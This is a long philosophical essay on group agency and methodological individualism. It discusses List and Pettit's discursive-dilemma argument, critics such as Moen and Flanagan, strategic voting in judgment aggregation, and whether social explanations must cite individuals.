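But the judges' attitudes to the procedure may not settle which procedure applies. Suppose the southern judges write down their answers to all three questions and a registrar works out the verdict. Parliament passes a law requiring the premise-based procedure, and the registrar applies it before the judges have heard of it. The verdict changes without any change in the judges' minds. A case like this supports Epstein (2022), who argues in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states* against the common practice of analysing a group's attitudes entirely in terms of its members' attitudes.

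Still, this is no evidence that the court has a mind of its own, because the legislators and the registrar, who settle what the judges' attitudes leave open, are also individuals. The example counts more against reducing a group to its members than against reducing it to individuals in general.

### What exactly is irreducible?

The obvious objection to the argument is that a set-wise function is still a function of individual attitudes. The premise-based court holds the defendant liable in 16 of the 64 profiles. We don't need to list them, because they are exactly those in which at least two judges find an obligation and at least two find a breach. Given the court's procedure, this condition is equivalent to a verdict of liability, and it concerns only the judges' opinions. Unlike Quinton's translation, it involves opinions on questions other than liability, but it is a reduction in the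 same sense as the one for the committee that approved a park, a library and a pool.

In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) direct this objection at step 4. In their reconstruction, List and Pettit's argument rests mainly on the assumption that systematicity is necessary for reducibility. Alexander and Morley grant that a group's decisions are easier to explain if each depends only on votes on the same question, but deny that they are otherwise impossible to explain. They also examine how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgements, and argue that groups can violate each of the theorem's four conditions in ways that are easy to explain by what individual members do. They accept that irreducible group agents may be possible, but want evidence that any actual group is one.

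List and Pettit can reply that they never claimed a group is something more than its organised members. Alexander and Morley quote a passage from *Group Agency* in which List and Pettit call a group's autonomy "epistemological rather than ontological in character". They mean that people who look only at individuals have little chance of understanding what a group is disposed to do, or of arguing and bargaining with it. A supplier who wants to know whether a large company will renew a contract usually learns more from the company's policies and past decisions than from its employees' opinions.

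Defenders of this argument also point out that many combinations of members and opinions can produce the same group attitude. O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, illustrates this with dots that form a shape on a page. Different dots could form the same shape, so the shape is not identical to any particular collection of dots. Pettit has compared the relation between a group and its members to that between a person and her neurons. Psychologists find patterns in what people do that would be very hard to see in a description of brain cells.

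How well this answer works depends on what "little chance" means, and Alexander and Morley distinguish two readings. If it means only that following every member takes too much time and skill, List and Pettit are right about many groups, but "irreducible" has traditionally meant more than "very difficult to explain". If it means that no description in terms of individuals could capture the relation even in principle, the claim is more interesting, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The court's 16 profiles show that a group attitude can arise in many ways and still have a short description in terms of individuals.

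The comparison with neurons also fits some groups better than others. We can't inspect somebody's neurons to find out whether she believes a contract is valid. But a court can publish its judges' opinions, and election officials count ballots by a rule that anyone can look up. A ministry in which hundreds of officials shape a policy through unwritten habits is more like a brain in this respect. A committee that uses Pettit's straw votes is too, because the members' initial opinions do not determine its final decision. Someone who wants to explain that decision in terms of individuals must follow the discussion as well as the first vote. That makes the explanation longer, but each step is still something a member thinks, says or does. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, doubts that group-level explanations have even a practical advantage, because members may misreport their beliefs.

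### Beliefs and weaker attitudes

Sylvan raises a different objection to step 4 in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), part of a symposium on the book in *Episteme*. Sylvan argues that List and Pettit's main inference is invalid. They observe that a group agent must often believe things that few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition must often depend on members' attitudes to other propositions. Sylvan replies that "depend on" is ambiguous, and that the second observation is true only on a reading that makes it irrelevant to reducibility. Sylvan also denies that the first observation supports irreducibility, because a group's belief in *p* may consist in members' attitudes to *p* that are weaker than belief.

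In the contract court, for example, Judges 2 and 3 personally believe that the defendant is not liable. But once the court has voted on the premises, both are willing to treat him as liable in their work. They sign the order and rely on it in later cases. If the court's belief that he is liable consists in this willingness, it depends on what the judges are willing to do about liability and not on their other attitudes. Their votes on the obligation and the breach explain why they are willing, but the votes are not part of the court's belief, just as a person's evidence can explain a belief without being part of it.

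On this account, proposition-wise supervenience holds again, but the group's attitudes supervene on what members accept for the group's purposes, which may differ from what they privately believe. This is compatible with the theorem, by which proposition-wise rules fail for some profiles, because the judges' attitudes of acceptance will not form every possible profile. All three judges accept whatever the procedure delivers, so their attitudes agree and are as consistent as its results. Sylvan supports the proposal with a simple theory of group belief and notes that such theories are popular among philosophers who study joint belief, although List and Pettit never discuss them.

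Acceptance may not cover every case. If Judge 2 refuses to sign the order and Judge 3 announces that she will ignore it, most lawyers would still say that the court has held the defendant liable, at least until somebody overturns the decision. One could also count acceptance by bailiffs and other courts, but then the court's view would no longer depend only on its members.

Sylvan also rejects List and Pettit's claim that groups depend on their members so holistically that facts about the members do not let us predict facts about the group. Sylvan considers this either false or uncontroversial. In the court's case, anyone who knows the procedure and all the judges' opinions can predict every verdict. Knowing only their opinions on liability is sometimes not enough, but hardly anyone would have expected it always to be.

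List and Pettit replied to all four commentators in the *Episteme Symposium on Group Agency* (2012). Two of the commentaries concern other parts of the book. In *Epistemology in Group Agency* (2012), Cariani criticises List and Pettit's measure of how well groups form true beliefs, but suggests that their own methods could meet the objections. In *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), Briggs discusses their view that the law should give group agents responsibilities and rights, though more limited rights than individuals have. Briggs thinks that nonreductionist views in the philosophy of mind can help them show that groups are fit for this standing, but questions some of their claims about the value of granting it.

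### Does the court have to be rational?

Critics have also challenged the first step of the argument, that an agent must be rational. Townsend asks why this should apply to a court before we know that it is an agent. A television station might ask three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* and *Mad Men*. Two viewers might want the diving, two might want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and two might want to keep *Mad Men*. Nobody would call the viewers irrational, because a different pair forms each majority. Townsend suggests that the court's votes look worse only because we have slipped from talking about majorities of judges to talking about "the court".

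Pettit can point out that the judges, unlike the three viewers, share the purpose of deciding cases according to law, and that contradictory findings get in the way. If the viewers bought the television station, they would have to fill the evening schedule, so the conflict would become their problem too. Townsend accepts that a shared purpose of this kind doesn't presuppose a group agent, since each member can intend that they achieve something together and expect the others to intend the same. But Townsend finds it harder to see how the members could then respond as a group unless they already formed one, and tentatively suggests that a group's standing as a person depends partly on recognition by others.

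O'Madagain describes a related regress. If a group settles questions in a fixed order, it must first choose the order. An argument for one order will have connected parts, which the group would also have to settle in some order. A group could stop the regress by following tradition, but then its rationality would rest on something it had not reasoned about. O'Madagain allows that individual reasoning probably starts in the same way, since people don't choose the order in which they become convinced of things.

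Neither difficulty prevents judges from adopting a consistent procedure, since each can have her own reasons for wanting one. This weakens the argument for irreducible attitudes, because if the judges' individual aims are enough to explain why the court avoids contradictions, its consistency alone is not evidence that it has such attitudes.

### Flanagan's argument from testimony

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the theorems but draws the opposite conclusion from List and Pettit's. According to Flanagan, the theorems and the way people talk about groups together imply that some of the intentions we identify in groups are either not rational or not determined by a rule, such as majority voting. List and Pettit assume that all are rational and infer that some are not determined by a rule. But this inference needs the unstated premise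 that we can identify a group's intention even if no rule determines it. Flanagan thinks this premise is false.

The reason lies in how we learn what others intend. We can find out that a prime minister intends to resign without knowing anything about her neurons, because she can tell us. Her press secretary may tell us instead, but only because the testimony originally came from the prime minister. Flanagan, like most philosophers, thinks that each person has a way of knowing her own mind that nobody else has. A company's press secretary can question the directors, but each director knows only her own intentions in this way, so nobody can give first-person testimony for the company.

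We must therefore work out a group's intentions from its members' attitudes. Flanagan argues that this requires a rule for which combinations of members' attitudes amount to which group intention. Every group intention we can identify must then be determined by a rule. Since not all of these intentions are both rational and determined by a rule, some are not rational.

Flanagan cites an actual example, the 1949 United States Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* The Court upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia bring certain suits in federal courts. Three of the nine justices supported the law on one ground and two on another. Six justices rejected the first ground, and seven rejected the second. Felix Frankfurter, who dissented, wrote that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Because five justices voted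 to uphold the law, lawyers still say that the Court upheld it.

Flanagan places limits on what a group can intend. When a council's majorities form a cycle, people hesitate to say what the council intends. They are much more willing to attribute an intention to a court whose majority votes for a result but rejects each ground for it. Flanagan proposes that a group's intentions must meet minimal conditions, such as transitivity, but need not fit the group's beliefs about the reasons for acting. An individual's intentions must do both, so a single theory of agency will not cover both individuals and groups.

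### Testing the step about testimony

Groups plausibly cannot testify as people do, but there are other ways to learn about intentions without examining what produces them. We can see that a dog intends to get through a fence without knowing anything about its brain. Flanagan argues that behaviour of this kind can reveal anger, say, but not a decision to ban a drug or offer a particular contract. This seems too strict. Suppose a town buys land on both banks of a river, orders an engineering survey and invites bids for a bridge. A visitor can infer that the town intends to build one without knowing how its council votes.

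Flanagan could answer that these acts belong to the town only because rules authorise certain officials to act for it. That is true, but rules that determine whose acts count as the town's don't specify how to derive its intentions from its councillors' attitudes. The visitor may know that the officials have authority without knowing whether the council voted, reached a compromise or let the mayor decide.

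Flanagan's conclusion also depends on a demanding idea of rationality. The premise-based procedure is a rule that always gives consistent results, but Flanagan says it doesn't make a group rational, because it excludes reflection. A rational agent who notices a conflict must go back and forth between her judgements and decide which to revise. A straw vote followed by a vote on what to revise would do better by this standard, and Flanagan allows that a group could follow such a procedure as a rule. The group's intentions would then presumably be both rational and determined by a rule. But a vote among three possible revisions could itself produce a majority cycle.

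Flanagan's negative conclusion therefore concerns the groups we actually talk about, which rarely hold second votes of this kind, and does not show that a rational group is impossible. One could also deny that a group has an intention when its majorities conflict. Pettit's 2001 version of the argument leaves this open, because its conclusion is only that groups need to reason collectively to have intentions. Flanagan thinks this gives up too much, since the idea of group agency is supposed to make sense of what people ordinarily say about courts and legislatures. In the *Tidewater* case, though, one can report that five justices voted to uphold the law and that their votes settled the matter without saying that the Court intended anything.

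### Consistency without an aggregation rule

Most of these arguments assume that a rational group forms its judgements by applying some procedure to its members' judgements. The philosopher Don Ross questioned this assumption in *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), his reply to a paper List and Pettit published the same year. Ross compares their theorem with Arrow's. Proposition-wise supervenience corresponds to Arrow's independence condition, and set-wise supervenience drops that restriction, which helps to explain why List and Pettit could not prove an impossibility theorem for it.

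But Ross thinks there are empirical reasons to doubt that rational groups need even set-wise supervenience. He argues that it is probably enough for a group's rationality and some of its members' behavioural dispositions to systematically affect each other. Consider a newspaper with a settled editorial line. New journalists learn the line and write accordingly, and those who can't bear it tend to leave. Their articles maintain the line, which shapes the habits of the next recruits. Two newspapers could employ people with the same private opinions and still have opposite lines, each consistent for decades.

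Such feedback would explain how a group stays consistent without a procedure that turns members' judgements into collective ones. The group would still depend on individuals, since the habits that sustain the newspaper's line belong to journalists and editors. The individualist would only have to give up the idea that members' beliefs about the issues are what matters.

Gaus makes a similar contrast in the *Episteme* symposium. *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012) describes List and Pettit's approach as constructivist, partly because it treats the discursive dilemma as a primary challenge for groups and gives qualified support to voting on the premises. Constructivists look for rationality in procedures that people design, while ecological theorists look for it in practices that work well in their setting, whether or not anyone designed them. The economist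 Robert Sugden, who reviewed *Group Agency*, also doubted that group agency requires procedures like List and Pettit's.

Markets can produce consistency that nobody designs. List describes prediction markets, where people trade bets on events such as elections. Suppose a bet that pays a dollar if a candidate wins costs 60 cents, and a bet that pays a dollar if she does not win costs 30. A trader can buy both for 90 cents and be certain of receiving a dollar. Traders who do this push up the prices until the two bets together cost a dollar. The market's estimates of the two probabilities then add up to one, although no trader needs to care whether they do. List calls this a by-product of market incentives and does not regard the market as an agent.

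Ecological consistency of this kind depends on someone having a reason to correct mistakes. Traders profit from removing contradictions between prices, and a newspaper that contradicts itself may lose readers. When an electorate votes for lower taxes in one referendum and higher spending in another, nobody earns a quick profit by reconciling the results. The correction may come only when the government runs short of money, and officials may then make different cuts from the ones most voters would have chosen.

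## Strategic voting and the case for doing without group agents

So far the judges of the contract court have voted as they believe. Judge 2 thinks that the defendant had an obligation but did not breach it. Under the premise-based procedure, voting honestly will help to hold him liable, even though she believes he kept his contract. She can prevent this by also voting that he had no obligation.

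| | Obligation? | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no (believes yes) | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes |
| Court | no | yes |

The defendant now wins because the court finds that he had no valid contract. Most of the judges agree with the verdict, but only Judge 3 believes the court's reason for it.

Judge 3 could get the same verdict by denying the breach. If both judges misreport, the court finds neither an obligation nor a breach, a combination that no judge believes. They don't need to know how their colleagues will vote, because a no on either question can never hurt a judge who only wants the defendant to win. Likewise, a judge who only wants the defendant to lose should say yes to both. So if all three care only about the verdict, each gives the same answer to both questions, and the court reaches the same verdict as it would by voting directly on liability. This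 changes the verdict only in the six profiles where honest majorities contradict each other. It changes the court's reasons in more profiles, since the court can then never find that a defendant had a contract and kept to it.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, separate the opportunity to manipulate a rule from the incentive to do so. A member has an opportunity if the group's view on some proposition differs from hers and she could make the two agree by misreporting her judgements. Whether she has an incentive depends on what she cares about. They prove that a rule with a universal domain never offers such an opportunity exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is monotonic if extra support for a proposition never turns the group's acceptance into rejection.

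An example shows why these two conditions are enough. Suppose the court finds a breach and Judge 2 disagrees. Under an independent rule, her answers to other questions can't affect that finding. She has already said no on the breach, and under a monotonic rule, switching to yes can't turn the court's yes into a no.

Independence and monotonicity are also both necessary. If a rule is not independent, there are two profiles in which every judge has the same view on the breach but the court does not. Suppose we change the first profile into the second one judge at a time. At some step the court's view on the breach flips, although the judge whose answers changed has kept her view on it. The court disagrees with her either before or after that step, and in that case she gains by submitting her other set of answers. If a rule is independent but not monotonic, some judge can turn the court's yes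 into a no by switching from no to yes. If she believes the answer is yes, she can therefore get the court to say yes by saying no herself.

Under the contract court's unanimity rule, the court answers yes only if all three judges do. This rule meets both conditions, so no judge can gain by lying. But once the court must also decide who pays costs, any independent rule that gives consistent and complete answers and respects unanimity must copy a single judge. On closely connected agendas, therefore, only a dictatorship can meet these requirements and be immune to manipulation. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had proved a similar theorem about elections. If at least three candidates can win, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences under every voting rule except dictatorship.

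In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the analysis to estimates. A member can manipulate an estimate if misreporting moves the group's figure towards her own. Expert 1 on the economic panel puts GDP per worker at 116 thousand euros, but the average of the three estimates is 103 thousand. If she reports 155 thousand, the average rises to 116 thousand. She cannot manipulate the median in this way. It is Expert 3's 106 thousand, and it stays there if Expert 1 reports anything above that figure and falls if she reports anything below it.

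But the panel might keep its figures consistent by multiplying the medians for productivity and employment, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. Expert 1 thinks GDP will be 2,900 billion. She can get roughly that figure by reporting about 27.4 million workers instead of the 25 million she expects, although this moves the panel's estimate of employment further from hers. Dietrich and List prove that, for connected variables like these, no rule is immune to manipulation if it accepts every consistent profile, always gives consistent estimates, treats members equally and is neutral between two rival camps. They add that whether people manipulate a rule when they can depends on what they know about others' judgements and how much they care about being truthful.

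### Moen's case against group agents

Several defenders of group agents, including List and Pettit, rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's interpretational account of agency. On this account, something is an agent if the best way to explain and predict its behaviour is to assume that it has the beliefs and desires it rationally ought to have, and that it acts on them. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. His favourite example is a chess computer. Working out its next move from its circuits would be hopeless, but a decent player can often predict the move by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win. When the computer breaks down, we have to take what Dennett calls the physical stance and look at its parts, which in the case of a group are its members.

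Moen accepts this test and argues that groups fail it. He defends eliminativism, the view that group agents are at most a figure of speech and that social explanations should do without them. According to the irreducibility argument, a group must form a view of its own when its members' honest votes conflict. Moen replies that members who care more about some propositions than others will vote to get the results they want instead of voting honestly, and that their preferences, rather than the group's procedure, will determine the group's view.

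To show this, Moen compares voting on the premises with voting directly on liability. If the judges care only about the verdict, the defendant wins either way. If they care about the reasons, voting on the premises gives them no incentive to lie, and the defendant is held liable. Moen thinks the defendant would also be held liable in a direct vote, because Judge 2 would vote for liability so that the court affirms the obligation, and Judge 3 so that it affirms the breach.

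This last step is less convincing than the others. A verdict of liability also commits the court to finding a breach, which Judge 2 denies, so she would vote for it only if she cared much more about the obligation than about the breach. And if the court votes only on liability, it affirms nothing about the contract unless some further rule derives findings from the verdict.

Moen's other argument concerns truth. An agent must form mostly true beliefs from the evidence it has, and List and Pettit describe members as the group's "eyes and ears". In an example Moen first used in 2019, a party of three votes on whether greenhouse gases cause global warming, whether the party should support cutting emissions if they do, and whether it should support cutting them. All three members believe that the gases cause warming. Two of them oppose cuts, so they vote against the first proposition to ensure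 the party has no reason to support cuts. The party then officially denies what every member believes. Moen argues that we can't make sense of this denial by treating the party as a rational agent with access to the evidence, but can easily explain it by what the two members wanted.

The two members did not need to lie. They also reject the second proposition, so the party would have no commitment to cutting emissions even if both voted honestly. Moen explains that they lie as insurance, because they don't know how the others will vote. But when he compares procedures, he assumes that members know how many others support each proposition. Both situations occur in real committees, but better-informed members need to make their group deny a plain fact less often.

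### Making honesty pay

List and Pettit know that members may vote strategically. They say their theory should work for "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient", and they suggest two ways to make honesty attractive. Moen discusses both.

One response to strategic voting is to take members' concerns as given and choose a voting procedure that suits them. If the judges care only about the verdict, they should vote directly on liability, and if they care only about the findings, they should vote on the premises. Either way, nobody has a reason to lie. Moen objects that the judges' concerns still determine the outcome, so the court gains no autonomy. The method also requires members to care about the same propositions. If one judge cares about the verdict and another about the law of contract, neither procedure suits both.

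The other way is to change what members care about, for example by building a culture in which colleagues respect honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen thinks this would work only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval, and give that approval to honest voters. He finds the second condition realistic in groups that meet often, but doubts the third. In the party, the two members who lie are a majority and both like the result, so it is hard to see who would reproach them. List and Pettit admit that they don't know how to bring about the right preferences.

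Moen concedes, however, that if members did prefer honesty for its own sake, the group's procedure would settle its attitudes, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. His case therefore depends on how often people vote strategically. The theorems show that opportunities to do so exist under almost any rule, but not that members notice or use them. An individualist need not concede this much anyway, because the opinions of honest judges, together with the procedure, still determine the verdict.

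### A bad agent or no agent?

Even if members often lie, the group may still be an agent. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit requires an agent to be reliable only in normal circumstances. He describes a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. Under some lighting it misjudges where a bottle is and may knock it off the table, but it is still a simple agent. Similarly, a court could be an agent even if it occasionally records a false finding because a judge misreported her opinion.

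Moen would answer that strategic voting is normal in groups. Individuals also hold false beliefs, but usually because the evidence was misleading or hard to obtain, whereas the party's members had the evidence and withheld it. Moen considers the objection that individuals do something similar, using the example of Linda, who ignores the evidence on climate change because she doesn't want to consume less. He replies that Linda has no smaller agents inside her, each with its own strategy, and he makes the same point against Pettit's comparison of a group's members to neurons.

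But on the interpretational account, it doesn't matter what an agent is made of. We can predict Linda's behaviour quite well by assuming that she wants to keep her way of life and rejects whatever threatens it. A journalist could predict the party's next statement on the climate in the same way, without knowing who its members are or how they voted. This makes the party look like a biased or dishonest agent. Moen thinks we have no good reason to suppose that the party, like its members, conceals its real belief. That is true if the party's only relevant behaviour is the vote, but we would have some reason if it also moved its headquarters to higher ground because of rising seas.

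Group agency may also require less of members than honesty. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit says that members must knowingly play their parts and accept that others play theirs, even if unwillingly. Judge 2 can lie about the obligation and still sign the order and follow the ruling in later cases. A lawyer whose client has a similar contract would then do better to study the published finding that such contracts are invalid than to ask what the judges privately believe.

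Strategic voting, however, weakens one argument for irreducible group attitudes. When all the judges care only about the verdict, the court holds the defendant liable exactly when most of them think he is. Quinton's simple translation, which failed for honest judges under the premise-based procedure, then works for the verdict, though it still fails for the court's reasons.

### When one vote hardly counts

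Moen's examples are small committees, where a single vote often decides the result. Suppose instead that a town of 10,001 voters will build a bridge only if separate ballots find it both necessary and affordable. A voter who thinks it necessary but too expensive could vote no on both questions. Her lie about necessity matters only if the other 10,000 voters split evenly on it. If each of them independently has a 52% chance of voting yes, the probability of an even split is about 1 in 376,000. If each has exactly a 50% chance, the probability is still only about 1 in 125. A slight preference for honesty could easily outweigh such a small chance of changing the result.

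Yet a voter whose vote almost never decides the result also has little reason to vote honestly for the sake of that result. List and Pettit describe a group whose members all believe a proposition but expect everyone else to vote against it. None of them thinks her own vote will matter, so even a slight wish to conform leads each to vote against the proposition, and the group rejects what they all believe. These voters are insincere without being strategic in Moen's sense, since none of them is trying to get the group to reject the proposition. Moen's claim that members control the outcome fits this case badly.

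Organised campaigns have more influence. The leaders of a campaign against the bridge could decide the result by telling thousands of supporters to vote no on both questions. The people who write the ballot paper may have even more power. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) adds such agenda control to his argument. Someone who wants the contract court to clear the defendant can put only liability to the vote, while someone who wants it to affirm the obligation can put the premises to the vote. A mayor could choose between one question about the bridge and two about its necessity and cost. This supports explaining a referendum by what particular people did, but those people are mostly leaders and officials rather than ordinary voters.

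### Useful fictions

*Groups as fictional agents* rests on the parsimony principle that we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. Moen argues that individuals' strategies explain what groups do, so groups are not real agents. But he thinks we can still talk as if they were, and defends three uses of such talk that Pettit distinguished in 2014.

An expressive fiction uses "the party wants lower taxes" as a short way of talking about the party's members. A pragmatic fiction, which Pettit traces to Hobbes, treats a group as a person whose representatives speak for it, which helps to give its decisions significance and legitimacy. A theoretical fiction makes the group part of a model, as when scholars of international relations treat two states as players who each decide whether to cut defence spending. Pettit rejects these readings for organised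 groups, although he accepts that talk of the electorate as an agent is sometimes metaphorical. He argues that if the theoretical fiction successfully predicts what a group does, the group's agency is not fictional. He is right on the interpretational account, unless explanations in terms of members do better. List now holds the stricter view that successful interpretation is only good evidence of agency, so he could accept that a model predicts well and still ask whether the group is an agent.

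Moen has applied the argument to politics and to morality. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* advises political scientists to keep analysing legislatures, parties and constituent assemblies in terms of their individual members, because treating these bodies as agents hides strategic voting and agenda control. In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2023), Moen argues that members control their group's attitudes through strategic behaviour and are therefore responsible for what it does.

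Such control is often shared in a way that makes responsibility hard to assign. If Judges 2 and 3 both lie, neither lie is necessary for the verdict, because the defendant would still win if either judge were honest. But Judge 2's lie causes the court to deny the obligation, and Judge 3's causes it to deny the breach.

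## Explaining collective outcomes by groups or by individuals

Moen advises political scientists to explain what legislatures and parties do by what their members do, which is a form of methodological individualism. On the strong version of this doctrine, social scientists should replace every explanation that cites a group or a social condition with one that cites individuals. On the weak version, they may say, for example, that a depression caused a war, but must always add how the depression changed what people believed and did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most holists today accept that individualist explanations are sometimes the right ones, but deny that they must always replace or complete explanations that cite groups or social conditions.

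### Regularities that outlast the individuals

List and Spiekermann try to say when an explanation has to cite the group. They accept that political facts supervene on facts about individuals, which seems to leave political facts with no causal role. According to what philosophers call the exclusion argument, if what individuals think and do is enough to bring about an outcome, a further fact about their group does not help cause it.

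The reply depends on what a cause is. For List and Spiekermann, a property causes an effect if it systematically makes a difference to it, meaning that, other things being equal, the effect occurs when the property is present and does not occur when it is absent. They apply this test to the Copenhagen climate summit, which they think failed partly because so many parties took part and had no common interest. If a few delegates had held slightly different views, there would still have been many parties without a common interest, and the summit would still have failed. The delegates' exact attitudes therefore did not make the difference. If fewer parties with more in common would have reached an agreement, then the number of parties and their lack of a common interest caused the failure.

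List and Spiekermann call this kind of causal relation microrealization-robust. They argue that an explanation must cite the higher level if and only if three conditions hold.

- We can describe the system at a higher and a lower level, for example as states or as citizens.
- Lower-level facts determine the higher-level property, but so many combinations of them can produce it that we cannot feasibly redescribe it in lower-level terms.
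- The causal relation persists when different lower-level facts produce the property.

One example is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another. Political scientists usually explain it by features of democratic government that favour compromise and cooperation. Very different constitutions, parties and citizens can produce those features. Even a fully accurate history of how certain ministers and voters avoided one war doesn't explain why other democracies, with different ministers and voters, also stayed at peace.

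This defence of group-level causes relies on the difference-making account. Someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect through a physical process can answer that only the ministers' orders caused the outcome. An earlier argument by Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson requires weaker assumptions. They compare two explanations of a rise in crime. One lists the people who lost their jobs and describes their frustration. The other cites the rise in unemployment, and so implies that if those people had not turned to crime, others would have. Even if only individuals are causes, the second explanation contains information that the first lacks. Which is more useful depends on who is asking, since a detective needs the names but a finance minister probably does not.

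### An election with many possible majorities

In the town where 5,200 of 10,000 voters chose a bridge over a ferry, the bridge would still have won if 199 of its supporters had switched sides. The number of different sets of voters who could have carried it has more than 3,000 digits. The fact that more than half voted for the bridge therefore passes the difference-making test, but the exact set of votes does not.

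This case fails the second condition for citing the group, though it looks like a perfect case for doing so. A short description in terms of individuals covers every set: "at least 5,001 residents voted for the bridge". The same is true of the 16 profiles in which the premise-based court finds a defendant liable.

Explaining why there was a majority may be harder. Suppose the fishing port that votes to keep paying for its old harbour has 10,001 voters, and each independently has a 55% chance of supporting the harbour when unemployment is high but a 45% chance when it is low. A majority is then almost certain to support the harbour when unemployment is high and oppose it when unemployment is low, although nobody can predict which residents will support it. Their reasons may also vary. One may have lost a job, another may have a son who can't find work, and a third may own a shop with fewer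 customers.

An individualist can again offer a count, such as "one adult in five has no job". But having a job involves an employer and a contract. In 1955 the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum argued that definitions of social terms always use other social terms. Defining a bank teller requires mentioning a bank, and defining a bank requires mentioning things like contracts and legal tender. Few holists now think that this alone makes social explanations indispensable, since two descriptions can differ in meaning and still pick out the same facts. But it makes it harder to say which explanations count as individualist. *Limits to Levels in the Methodological Individualism-Holism Debate* (2021) argues that the usual contrast between individual and social levels is misleading, because many explanations that pass as individualist span several levels.

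Robustness also comes in degrees. If the harbour wins by 5,001 votes to 5,000, any one of its supporters could have reversed the result by voting the other way. High unemployment may explain why the harbour got as many votes as it did, but not why it won. Explaining the win may require knowing about a small event, such as a bus breaking down on the way to the polling station.

### The case for always going to individuals

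Individualists have offered several reasons why such explanations are at best provisional. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thinks that to explain something is to give its mechanism, to "open up the black box and show the nuts and bolts". The sociologist James Coleman drew explanations of this kind as a boat-shaped diagram, which runs down from a social condition to what individuals believe and want, across to what they do, and up to a social result. In the port, unemployment makes residents worry about their income, the worry leads them to vote for the harbour, and their votes keep it open.

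Looking for the mechanism can show that a plausible explanation is wrong. Some Marxists claimed that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers to hold down wages. Elster pointed out that an individual employer has little reason to leave workers unemployed, because she profits from hiring anyone who brings in more than he costs, while most of the benefit of lower wages goes to her rivals. The economist Mancur Olson had made a similar point about interest groups in 1965. Even if most of a town's residents would gain from a campaign for lower rents, each may prefer to leave the work to others.

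This is a good reason to look for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that every explanation without one is incomplete. A voter's worry leads to a vote through a mechanism in the brain, which in turn has a chemical mechanism. If an explanation had to include all of these, no election would ever have been explained. The mechanism behind a social fact may also consist of smaller groups, such as party branches, rather than individuals. And some questions can be answered without a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers why the French Revolution broke out in 1789 and not in 1750. One answer is that by 1789 the state was economically weak, because it had spent heavily on the American War of Independence and faced growing competition from England. An account of what this led particular people to believe would answer a different question.

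Watkins thought that individualist explanations go deeper. He called an explanation of inflation in terms of unemployment "half-way" and contrasted it with "rock-bottom" explanations, which derive social events from people's dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations. But he allowed that half-way explanations can be true, and sometimes they tell us all we want to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on methodological individualism discusses the fall in violent crime in the United States in the 1990s, when New York and San Francisco policed their streets very differently but had similar declines. This suggests that policing was not the main reason. If the reason turned out to be that there were fewer young men, knowing what individual offenders thought might add little to the explanation.

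The demand for depth also gives no reason to stop at individuals, since biologists can go deeper. In a passage that Van Bouwel quotes, Watkins called human dispositions a "natural stopping-place" because everyone knows them from daily life. This is a different reason for stopping at individuals, and it is closer to Weber's view that we understand social events through the motives of the people involved. Hayek gave the example of a regular connection between the first frost and the price of wheat. We understand it only when we see that an early frost reduces the harvest, so that sellers compete less and buyers compete more.

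But motives do not always explain choices. If some voters tend to pick the first name on the ballot without realizing it, their reasons for voting as they did will not explain that candidate's extra votes. Even where motives explain what happens, it may not matter whose they are. Hayek described how a path forms in a wood. Each walker takes the easiest way through and makes it slightly easier for the next, until there is a path that nobody planned. To explain the path, we need to know what a typical walker wants but not who the walkers were, because others would have made a path too.

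Weber would have accepted this, because his sociology explains behaviour by a model of a typical agent rather than by the motives of particular people. His individualism is therefore compatible with a regularity that persists when the individuals change, provided the new individuals act for the same sort of reason. List and Spiekermann have a stronger case when the reasons change too, as they may in the port, where no single model fits the jobless resident, the worried parent and the shopkeeper.

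The last argument for methodological individualism is moral and political. Hayek and Popper feared that thinking in terms of collectives encouraged totalitarianism. Hayek also thought that economists who reason about the unemployment rate can easily forget that it sums up countless separate decisions, and so overestimate how well a government can control it. But Schumpeter had already said that socialists could use methodological individualism too. Van Bouwel points out that Elster combined it with Marxism, although other Marxists, such as Ernest Mandel, objected. Explanations by social conditions could also encourage bad policies and still be true.

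Each of these arguments identifies something that individualist explanations often do well. A historian who wants to know whom to blame for a war needs an individualist explanation, and so does an economist who suspects that a supposed class interest gives nobody a reason to act. But none of the arguments shows that individualist explanations are better for every question, or that every explanation by social conditions needs an individualist one to supplement it.

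### Arrow on social variables

Arrow, who did much to give economics its modern form, argued in *Methodological Individualism and Social Knowledge* (1994) that economists constantly rely on social variables that are not attached to any particular individual, even though economics has a reputation as the most individualist of the social sciences. Prices are the simplest example. In the standard model of a competitive market, each buyer and seller takes the price of bread as given when deciding how much to buy or sell, so the price helps to explain everyone's choice even though no single person chooses it.

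Knowledge is another example. What a baker can produce depends on techniques that other people discovered and passed on. Each baker's knowledge is in her own head, but to explain how she got it, or why so many bakers share it, we have to describe how information spreads.

General equilibrium theory, which Arrow helped to create, explains how all markets clear at once. The sociologist Lars Udehn has cited it as an explanation by individuals alone. *Meanings of methodological individualism* disagrees and quotes Arrow's remark that "individual behavior is always mediated by social relations". Trade requires property rights, a way to enforce contracts, and a language for stating prices, even if the theory's equations leave them out.

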